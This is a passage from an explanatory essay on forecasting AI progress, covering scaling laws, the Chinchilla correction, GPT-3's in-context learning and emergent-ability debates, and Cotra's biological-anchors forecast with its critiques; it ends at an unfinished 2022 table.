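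To find C for GPT-3, start with the number of operations. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out the adjustments takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the total is

6 × 175 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9 ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

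or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Raising 3,640 to the power −0.048 gives 0.675, and multiplying by 2.57 gives a loss of 1.73 nats. If the curve continued, ten times as much compute would bring the loss to 1.55, and a thousand times as much to 1.24.

GPT-3's loss was about 25% lower than GPT-2's when both are measured in nats. *The Scaling Hypothesis* claims that the loss halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. The 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 on WebText. Kaplan and colleagues state their losses in nats, and their compute law gives 1.76 for a model with GPT-3's budget, close to the 1.73. In nats, a perplexity of 10 is a loss of 2.30, which is also what their parameter law predicts for a model of GPT-2's size.

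Even that figure is rough because the two models were predicting different text. OpenAI drew 60% of GPT-3's training mix from Common Crawl, a large copy of the web, and only 22% from the enlarged WebText. The correction matters when inferring ability from loss. Branwen noted how much GPT-3 had gained from a 50% improvement and asked what another 30% would bring. On the corrected figures, GPT-3's new abilities came with a fall in loss of only about a quarter, so the 30% fall from the next thousandfold increase in compute would be slightly larger than the last one.

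### The Chinchilla correction

Developers followed the advice to build larger models. By the end of 2021, several had trained models of 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, nearly all on about 300 billion tokens. One was DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on Gopher, found a power law across models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but Gopher did noticeably worse than that law predicted. Either the law did not hold at that size or Gopher had not trained for long enough.

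Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found strong evidence that Gopher needed more training. They trained more than 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is never fully predictable. Kaplan's power laws, by contrast, fall towards zero. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results.

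Since compute C is about 6 × N × D, increasing N at fixed compute means reducing D. The best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for N in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. By Hoffmann's estimates, a developer with ten times the compute should make both the model and the dataset about three times larger.

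The 0.46 estimate came from the formula above, with a reported range of only 0.454 to 0.455. That range is surely too narrow, since it excludes the other two estimates, but all three are far from 0.73.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each step. Developers normally lower it gradually over a training run, and the final reduction lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model and recorded losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. Kaplan and colleagues had checked that the schedule made little difference to fully trained models, but they advised stopping well before models were fully trained. Many of their models also had under 100 million parameters, and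 the best model size does not follow a perfectly straight line as compute grows, so trends fitted to small models may not hold for larger ones.

To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% and did better in 51 subjects. On 62 varied tasks from BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. This was only one comparison at large scale, but the difference was large and in the predicted direction.

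Chinchilla complicates the case for scale because it improved on Gopher without more compute, so the gain counts as algorithmic progress. But the new idea was only a better way to divide compute between model size and data, and it made further scaling more productive. It also made data a more serious constraint. Under the new rule, a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, about 70 times as many as GPT-3 used. Branwen had thought running out of text was one way scaling might fail.

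The general form of the laws has held up better than Kaplan's advice. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports new training runs in which loss and the best model size for ordinary next-token models again approximately follow power laws.

### From loss to capability

These laws predict only a model's average error, but a forecaster needs to know what the model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that steady improvement in the loss might hide what look like changes in kind, just as an economy can grow smoothly while the technologies behind it arrive one at a time. Bowman (2023) writes in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that later models predictably become more capable as developers spend more, but that many important behaviours appear unpredictably.

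An average can also hide very different changes. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, fell from 35.8 to 20.5, a 16% fall in loss. Unlike most words in ordinary text, the last words of LAMBADA passages depend on following the whole passage. Perplexity on those words fell from 8.6 to 3.0, a 49% fall in loss.

The irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have, makes the percentages still harder to interpret. If it were 1.0 nat on GPT-3's text, going from 1.73 to 1.55 would remove a quarter of the avoidable loss but only a tenth of the total. If the irreducible loss were higher, the same step would remove a larger share of the avoidable loss.

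A compute-based forecast still needs a value for T, the compute that a capability requires. A forecaster could get T from a scaling law by guessing the loss at which the capability appears. On the GPT-3 fit, reaching a loss of 1.5 nats takes about 74,000 petaflop/s-days, or 20 times GPT-3's compute. But the curve is so flat that a small error in the guessed loss produces a large error in T. If the capability needs a loss of 1.4 nats, T is four times higher, and if it needs 1.2, about a hundred times higher.

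## 2020: GPT-3 and learning from examples in the prompt

In May 2020, OpenAI published results for GPT-3 and seven smaller models, which let readers compare the fall in loss with scores on dozens of tasks. Brown and colleagues focused on in-context learning, in which a model does a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters.

### Putting the task in the prompt

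In one of their tasks, the last letters of each word had moved to the front. A short prompt for it might read:

```
lyinevitab = inevitably
ketmar = market
enwood =
```

A model that picks up the pattern continues with "wooden". It does this by predicting the next token as usual, and its parameters don't change. A user who then wants a French translation only has to write a different prompt.

The usual method in 2020 was fine-tuning. A developer updated a pretrained model's parameters by training it further on labelled examples of a single task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. Fine-tuning generally raised scores, but every task needed its own data set, and a model could learn the quirks of that data set instead of the task.

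Brown and colleagues never fine-tuned GPT-3. In their few-shot tests they usually gave it 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens it could read at once. They compared this with one-shot tests, with a single example, and zero-shot tests, with only an instruction.

GPT-3 got 3.7% of words right on the moved-letters task with no examples, 21.7% with one and 37.9% with 100. Text on the web rarely contains words scrambled this way, so GPT-3 probably learned the rule from the prompt. In contrast, it must have learned French during training, and the examples in a translation prompt may only have shown it which skill to use. Brown and colleagues called both cases "in-context learning" and left open how often each occurred.

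### Results by size

The eight models had between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. They used GPT-2's design, except that some layers had a form of attention that uses less compute and covers mostly nearby tokens. OpenAI trained all eight on the same amount of text, so compute rose with size, from 2.6 petaflop/s-days for the smallest to 3,640 for GPT-3.

The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the model sizes. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, which the models had to answer from memory. The SuperGLUE score is an average over eight tests of language understanding.

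| Test | Prompt | 125 million | 2.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Zero-shot | 42.7 | 67.1 | 72.5 | 76.2 |
| | Few-shot | 22.0 | 78.1 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA | Zero-shot | 4.2 | 31.3 | 41.8 | 64.3 |
| | Few-shot | 7.0 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| SuperGLUE | Zero-shot | 40.6 | 50.1 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| | Few-shot | 50.2 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 73.2 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | Zero-shot | 0.7 | 1.1 | 15.4 | 76.9 |
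| | Few-shot | 2.0 | 8.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |

GPT-3 beat the previous best scores on LAMBADA and TriviaQA, which were both 68.0. The TriviaQA record was held by a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 was far behind the best fine-tuned system, which scored 89.0. But with fewer than eight examples per task, it outscored a version of BERT-Large, a Google language model from 2018, that had been fine-tuned on 125,000 examples.

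Brown and colleagues reported that the advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompts often grew with model size, and took this as a sign that larger models learn better from examples. The results in the table only partly support this. On TriviaQA, the advantage rose to 16 points at 13 billion parameters, then fell to 7 for GPT-3, which could already answer without examples. On addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 73.0 with one example and 55.5 with 50, so extra examples could lower scores. On average across 42 tests, though, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores.

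Arithmetic was the clearest advance on GPT-2, which could not work out that two trophies plus one makes three. GPT-3 solved 80% of three-digit additions, about 25% of four-digit ones and about 10% of five-digit ones. The researchers searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17, so GPT-3 could not have memorised many of the answers. Its errors, such as failing to carry a 1, also suggested that it was attempting the calculation.

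When about 80 Americans tried to tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Accuracy was 76% for articles written by the smallest model.

### Failures and leaked test questions

GPT-3 did badly at comparing two pieces of text. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, where guessing would give 50%. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one statement follows from another, the smaller models did no better than chance. GPT-3 reached 40% on the hardest round, where chance is 33%. None of the models could reverse the letters of a word. GPT-3 also struggled with questions such as whether cheese would melt in a fridge, and its longer texts lost coherence or contradicted themselves.

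Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 did poorly at comparing sentences because of its design, since it processes text only from left to right and cannot go back over the first sentence in light of the second. Their paper did the most for the scaling hypothesis, but they did not endorse its strong form, because they doubted that prediction alone would be enough. They wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", and proposed adding images, reinforcement learning or goals learned from people.

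Test questions in the training data were another problem. OpenAI had tried to remove them, but a programming error left many in place, and training the model again would have cost too much. The researchers marked every question that shared a long run of words, usually 13, with the training data, and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. They marked more than half the questions on a quarter of the tests, yet most scores hardly changed, including the score on LAMBADA, which moved by less than half a point.

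The researchers found two doubtful cases. On PIQA, a test of everyday physics, the score was 3 points lower without the marked questions. On the Winograd pronoun test it fell by 2.6%, and 132 of the 273 questions had appeared in the training data in some form. They also dropped several language-modelling tests that were almost entirely in the training data. They admitted that the unmarked questions might happen to be easier, which would hide the effect of memorising. But the difference in difficulty would have to nearly cancel that effect on dozens of tests, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the main results.

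### Which results had anyone predicted?

A forecaster might have been surprised that the loss kept falling, that learning from examples improved with size, or that a single model did so many tasks without being trained for each one.

OpenAI's researchers had predicted the fall in loss with a January 2020 formula, which gave a figure close to GPT-3's actual loss. The GPT-3 paper also credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would bring continued gains. Other informed people expected the opposite. In *Experience Grounds Language*, published a month before GPT-3, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) noted that a recent doubling of model size had added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, and concluded that making models even larger was not the way forward. Branwen had interpreted the same series of models in much the same way. He writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that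 he thought the curve had started to bend and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify.

There is weaker evidence that researchers predicted in-context learning. GPT-2 had already responded to examples in the prompt, and Brown and colleagues wrote that it was "plausible" that this ability would grow as the loss fell. But they published that reasoning along with the results and gave no numerical prediction.

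The GPT-2 paper had argued that a large enough language model would learn many tasks as a by-product of predicting text, but it did not specify which tasks or how large the model would need to be.

People later argued online about whether GPT-3 had broken with past trends. One participant called the result relatively predictable because GPT-3's score on the Penn Treebank news text was close to what extending the trend line would give. A critic asked who had predicted in 2018 that a model with 1.5 billion parameters would behave like GPT-2, and that a model ten times larger would follow instructions and learn from a few examples. The participant could not name anyone, but replied that this was a far more specific demand.

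Both had a point. A trend in perplexity was available in 2018, and GPT-3 stayed close to it, but nobody knew what a given perplexity would allow a model to do. Another participant contrasted this with Go, where programs and human professionals both have numerical ratings, so a forecaster can extend the programs' trend line to the human level and predict when they will start to win. No equivalent line existed for following instructions or adding numbers.

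The critic's side also argued that nobody could make such predictions, because they would have been so valuable that anyone able to make them would have done so. That seems right about 2018, but it doesn't show that the believers in smooth trends had predicted something false, since they mostly hadn't made predictions about abilities.

The falling loss was consistent with both the scaling view and the breakthrough view. Someone who believed that general abilities need new concepts could accept that a larger network would predict text better and still expect it to be no better at learning a new task. The growth in few-shot ability was evidence against that expectation.

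### "A disappointing paper"

OpenAI published no blog post about GPT-3, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* says the announcement sank "almost without a trace" until the company gave some outsiders access.

The blogger nostalgebraist, an early reader, called GPT-3 a "disappointing paper". nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, later explained that the disappointment was with how OpenAI had tested the model. A researcher can test whether a mouse can find its way through a maze by putting food at the end, which gives the mouse a reason to try. GPT-3 has no such reason to do its best, because its training rewarded it only for continuing text, including text by people who make mistakes. A bad prompt can therefore hide an ability. The score also combines the ability to do a task with the ability to guess from the prompt what the task is, and larger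 models improve at both.

The blogger's strongest evidence was that, on most tasks, GPT-3 with a few examples did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which was 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do much better than the prompts showed, or making the network 500 times larger had added very little. At first, nost wrote that no one knew which was true, but withdrew that claim in November 2021. In March of that year, researchers had reported that training the prompt instead of writing it by hand made GPT-type models about as good as BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. This suggests that GPT-type models could do better than hand-written prompts showed, although nost knew of no such test on a model as large as GPT-3.

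The comparison also leaves out GPT-3's new ability to do all the tasks with one set of parameters, whereas BERT-Large had to be fine-tuned separately for each. A forecaster interested in generality should give this difference more weight than the scores on any one test.

On the larger question, nost accepted that the loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would need most human abilities. The disagreement was over how quickly added compute would make models more intelligent. The scaling laws matter a great deal if ten times the compute makes a model noticeably more intelligent, but they have no practical importance if that takes 10^100 times the compute. In the terms of a compute-based forecast, nost thought T might be finite but out of reach. In the post, nost predicted that larger models would be useful for routine language work but weak at abstract reasoning. Later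 systems did much better than predicted at mathematics and programming, but their developers had added other kinds of training, so they are not a clean test of what larger copies of GPT-3 would have done.

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 for *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020 with short stories about everyday situations. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis concluded that it had no reliable grasp of the world, and that nobody could tell in advance which questions it would get right. Their examples show that GPT-3 was unreliable, but they don't measure how often it would fail, because Marcus and Davis chose questions to look for weaknesses and tried only a few of the many possible wordings of each.

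### Branwen's essay and the other laboratories

Branwen saw the same flaws as a reason for optimism. GPT-3 had learned to follow examples even though it used an old design, was trained only on text and was often given poor prompts. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that better versions should therefore be easy to build. It estimates that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, and that models with trillions of parameters would cost between $10 million and $100 million.

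In the essay, Branwen also suggested why scale might produce general skills. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so at first it memorises. But it cannot store every sum on the internet, so with enough varied data, predicting well takes less space with the general method. This fits GPT-3's ability to solve sums it had not memorised, though Branwen gave no way to calculate when the switch would occur.

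Google had the chips, money and researchers to build a larger model before OpenAI did. Branwen's explanation for why it didn't was that its laboratories didn't believe in the scaling hypothesis. In his account, Google Brain preferred work that could soon go into products such as Google Translate. DeepMind accepted only the weak scaling hypothesis, and its secure funding gave it no reason to take the risk. OpenAI had neither Google's money nor DeepMind's staff, so, like a start-up, it bet on an idea that its rivals thought was wrong.

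The laboratories might instead have held back because of cost or because they had other uses for their chips. But the essay does give one piece of evidence for its account. Months after GPT-3, Branwen could find no other new model that used all its parameters on every token and was even as large as Turing-NLG, Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model from February 2020. The essay's forecast was too cautious. Branwen thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race, but several had trained models of GPT-3's size or larger by the end of 2021.

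### How a model learns from its prompt

To explain in-context learning, some researchers have looked for the parts of the network that do it, and others have asked what calculation the network carries out.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it uses. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Janelle Brown" and the latest word is "Janelle", the head predicts "Brown". The researchers found that these heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier text. Disabling the heads in small models reduced this ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened together.

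Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, started from the calculation. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model that predicts it well must work out which. A prompt full of examples sets the same problem. If c stands for a possible task, then

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | prompt, c) × p(c | prompt)

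where the sum runs over tasks. Each example raises the last factor for the right task and lowers it for the others. This has the same form as Draper's average over statistical models. Xie and colleagues proved that such a predictor learns from examples when the training text follows certain simple rules, and small networks trained on artificial text of that kind did so.

On this account, examples mainly identify a task the model already knows. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), by Min, Lyu and colleagues, supports this view. They replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, and scores on many classification tasks barely fell. But in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, so that a positive film review counted as negative. Small models mostly ignored the reversal, while large ones tended to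 follow it. Larger models can therefore take a new rule from the prompt, as GPT-3 seems to have done with scrambled words.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, in 12 language models. Few-shot performance depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models, and many of those heads had been induction heads earlier in training. The simple copying done by induction heads may therefore be a step towards recognising tasks. None of this work lets a forecaster calculate how large a model must be before it can learn a particular task from its prompt.

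### Sudden gains in ability

As GPT-3 models grew, their loss fell smoothly, but their arithmetic improved abruptly. With examples in the prompt, the model with 6.7 billion parameters solved 0.9% of three-digit additions, the one with 13 billion solved 8.4%, and the full-size GPT-3 solved about 80%. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) used this case to argue that developers can predict a model's loss much better than its specific abilities.

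The same year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Its dozens of examples included WiC, the word-meaning test on which GPT-3 had scored no better than chance. Brown and colleagues had attributed that weakness to GPT-3's design, which reads text only from left to right. Google's PaLM also read only from left to right, but it used about eight times GPT-3's training compute and did better than chance, so a larger model could at least partly overcome the weakness.

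Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps usually came from how researchers scored the tests. An exact-match test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets an answer of L digits right with probability p^L. When p rises steadily, the test score therefore stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then appears to jump. They found that over 90% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement looked much smoother.

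GPT-3's own figures show how far this goes. Treating every answer as three digits long, the exact scores convert as follows:

| Parameters | Whole answer right | Implied chance per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 11% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.9% | 21% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 44% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

Converting the scores to per-digit accuracy removes much of the final jump. That jump also spans a roughly 13-fold increase in size, because OpenAI trained no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. But even after the conversion, a 50-fold increase in size added about 10 points per digit, and the next doubling added more than 20. Improvement did speed up there, unless the assumption that digits are independent is badly wrong.

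The scoring argument is also of limited use to a forecaster. A person who needs a correct sum cannot use one that is nearly correct, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A smoother measure helps only if the forecaster chooses it before the larger model exists and knows what score the task requires.

Later work has narrowed the dispute without ending it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tests, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then rose, even under smooth scoring rules. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tried to forecast such thresholds. Fine-tuning small models on a task made the ability appear at a smaller scale, and the researchers used the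 results to estimate when it would appear without fine-tuning. In some cases this worked for models with up to four times the compute of those fine-tuned, a much smaller increase than from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed published attempts to predict performance on particular tasks from loss, and found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could change whether a trend appeared.

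## Biological anchors, 2020 to 2026: a forecast model built on scaling

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate T, the compute that transformative AI requires. The scaling laws for language models don't give a value for T. She wrote most of her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), between May 2019, three months after GPT-2, and July 2020, soon after GPT-3. In it, she gave a probability of about 90% that some amount of compute she could estimate would be enough for transformative AI with the methods of the time. Earlier forecast models had mostly left out that possibility. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

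### Six estimates of the compute required

Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model if researchers had the algorithms of 2020, a few years to prepare and all the data they needed. She made six estimates, or "anchors", each starting from a biological quantity.

Three of them start from the speed of the brain, which she put at about 10^15 operations per second, ten times Moravec's 1998 figure. She assumed that a neural network would need 10^16, because the designs of 2020 were probably less efficient than the brain. In existing networks, the number of parameters rises in step with the number of operations. On that pattern, the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Its training compute is then

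training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the number of operations per subjective second, or second of experience at human speed. D is the number of data points. Cotra estimated it from the model's size using Kaplan's scaling law, and her median was about 22 trillion. H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time the model must work through before the training program can score its performance.

For predicting the next token, H is about a second. For a program that answers customers' calls, it is at most the few minutes a call lasts, and probably much less, since much of the training goes into learning to write sensible English. But if a model must learn to master unfamiliar skills over several months, a single data point might be one whole attempt. With F at 10^16 and D at 22 trillion, training takes about 2 × 10^29 FLOP if each data point lasts a second, 2 × 10^34 if it lasts a day and 7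 × 10^36 if it lasts a year. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | About 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, seconds or minutes per data point | About 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | About 10^33 | 10% |
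| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, hours or days per data point | About 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, months or years per data point | About 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | About 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^15 operations per second by a billion seconds and got 10^24 FLOP. She then multiplied the result by 1,000, partly because AI systems needed far more experience than people. GPT-3's training text amounted to about 100 lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had practised for 10,000 lifetimes. She described the factor of 1,000 as somewhat arbitrary.

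For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10^16 seconds of evolution by 10^25 operations per second. She got the second figure by assuming that 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with about the brainpower of a nematode, a tiny worm.

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but shrinks the model to 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. With about one data point per parameter, each about five years long, the formula gives

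10^16 × 1.7 × 10^8 × 7.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^33 FLOP

Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a compact model. By the same reasoning, training a mouse-sized version to learn new video games would have cost only a few million dollars in 2020, but nobody had managed it.

### From anchors to probabilities

Before assigning the weights, Cotra reduced the probability of compute requirements that companies could already afford. AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP. She argued that if a transformative model needed only that much, or slightly more, some company would already have trained one, or at least a model with a massive economic effect. She therefore ruled out values below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, which is why its median is closer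 to 10^28 than to the original 10^27.

The argument depends on the assumption that companies would have recognised the opportunity. According to Branwen, Google failed to do so before GPT-3. But the adjustment had little effect on the final forecast, because it removed about 10% of the short-horizon anchor and less than 5% of each of the others.

Cotra said that the weights depended on intuition. She treated the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default, because it assumes no shortcut for teaching long-term skills, and thought there was an 80% chance that it or something needing less compute would work. She could see how someone might put the chance at a third, but not much lower. She would have accepted a weight of 25% on "none of these", but didn't see how anyone could defend 50%. One of her reasons was that AlphaStar had used less computation than a single second of evolution. On the evolution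 anchor, it should therefore have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

In Draper's terms, the seven weights are branch weights, and the spread within each anchor is an input range. The spread was wide, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude for the lifetime and evolution anchors. The exact weights have limited influence on the median. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the high and low anchors roughly cancel, so a forecaster who kept only the medium-horizon anchor would get almost the same date.

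Cotra turned the requirement into a date by projecting spending on training, the price of compute and how quickly better algorithms would reduce T. According to Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Forecasters who largely accepted the inputs could still reject that result. In 2022, a tournament on threats to humanity asked superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, about several quantities in Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that, with their answers as inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When organisers asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%. Prices and spending can't explain the gap, since the 35% already uses the superforecasters' own figures. They must have put T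 much higher than Cotra did, or doubted that reaching it would produce transformative AI.

### Steady progress and breakthroughs

Cotra divided algorithmic progress into breakthroughs and steady, incremental gains. A breakthrough, like McCarthy's missing idea, makes it broadly feasible to train a transformative model where it was previously impossible or astronomically difficult.

For incremental progress, Cotra relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained leading image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 and stopped each one when it matched AlexNet's accuracy. The newest, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The compute required halved about every 16 months over those seven years. Cotra also had a summary of an older study of six fields, mostly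 outside machine learning, in which halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months.

Cotra chose slower rates for her model, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a clear test such as image recognition, but nobody can measure progress on training a transformative model because none exists. Halving the compute needed to train one might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Over ten years, a 16-month halving time reduces T about 180-fold, while a three-year halving time reduces it tenfold. Cotra wrote, in a passage reprinted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

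The forecast made little allowance for breakthroughs. In the 10% branch where T exceeds the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that nobody would develop transformative AI this century, even with new ideas. She recognised that in the other branches researchers might also find a different and cheaper route, which would make her probabilities too low for distant years such as 2075. She thought her probabilities for near years such as 2025 were too high, because developers might have enough compute but lack the data or be delayed by testing and regulation. She treated the output as a rough central estimate.

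### A simplified calculation

The effect of the growth rate is easiest to see with one anchor. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^34, which is 10^11 times as much. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the wait is

years = log(10^11) / log(g) = 11 / log(g)

with logarithms to base 10. Alexander puts the growth that Cotra expected at 3.6-fold a year and the growth measured since 2020 at 10.7-fold. At 3.6-fold, the wait is about 20 years, which gives 2040. At 10.7-fold it is about 11 years, which gives 2031.

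This arithmetic is simpler than Cotra's model, which averaged over all the anchors and did not hold growth constant. Her median was about 2050 rather than 2040, partly because she expected spending to rise more slowly once training runs had become very expensive.

### Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2021

Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole method as unsound in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue in which he argues with Moravec, an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy and other forecasters who start from biology. He objected that brains and AI systems use computation too differently for one to indicate how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects general AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that forecasters reject that comparison only because they know how differently brains and chips use energy, and that they would also reject the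 comparison based on computation if they knew as much about how each uses it.

He also argued that such estimates were more likely to be too high than too low, because the most efficient known way to build a mind needs less compute as researchers learn more. Around 2006, someone estimated that repeating evolution would take roughly 10^43 operations and concluded that AI was far off. Yudkowsky thought at the time that this figure was absurdly high, even though he did not foresee that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, would become the alternative that needed less compute. He expected Cotra's figure to prove too high for the same reason, and argued that widening her range would not help because it would still be centred on the wrong value.

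The spokesman answers that the model already includes algorithmic progress, with compute requirements halving every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that researchers would switch to different methods rather than make the same ones more efficient, and that nobody could graph the growth of the knowledge needed to find them. He also suspects that the halving time gave Cotra room to arrive at a conventional answer. He cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always place strong AI 30 years in the future, as Cotra did in 2020.

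Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a prediction of how AI would be built. If a brute-force method becomes affordable in some year, somebody will probably have used that method or a cheaper one by then. The model therefore gives a soft upper limit on the date, and a new paradigm would only bring the date forward. He thought even the amount of computation evolution had used was relevant, because human engineers can probably use computation at least as well as evolution did. He would also take seriously a forecast based on power consumption if AI systems had improved steadily as they used more power and were now approaching the brain's level.

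He was also unimpressed by Platt's law. His own median was about 40 years away, while others who had read the same report had medians of 15 years or less. A reader who fitted a line to past forecasts agreed that the law matched them poorly, unless he left out every predicted date after 2100.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed most directly about whether the brute-force method would work at all. The method can set an upper limit on the date only if it succeeds once developers can afford it. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky didn't expect the exact GPT design to be enough, but he thought something close to it was a strong contender, given decades to add new ideas and training tasks.

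Cotra and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Compute requirements fell faster than Cotra assumed, as Yudkowsky's argument about growing knowledge implied. But models derived from GPT-3 kept improving well past the point where Yudkowsky expected them to stall, though developers also changed how they trained them. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits Yudkowsky with a sound argument for dates before 2050, since either deep learning would succeed early or people would find something better while they waited. Alexander thinks the first has happened and that no new paradigm has appeared. He counts the recent gains from letting models reason longer before answering as a change within the existing paradigm. Someone with a lower standard for a new paradigm could reasonably disagree.

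### Cotra's 2022 update

In August 2022, Cotra published new estimates:

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
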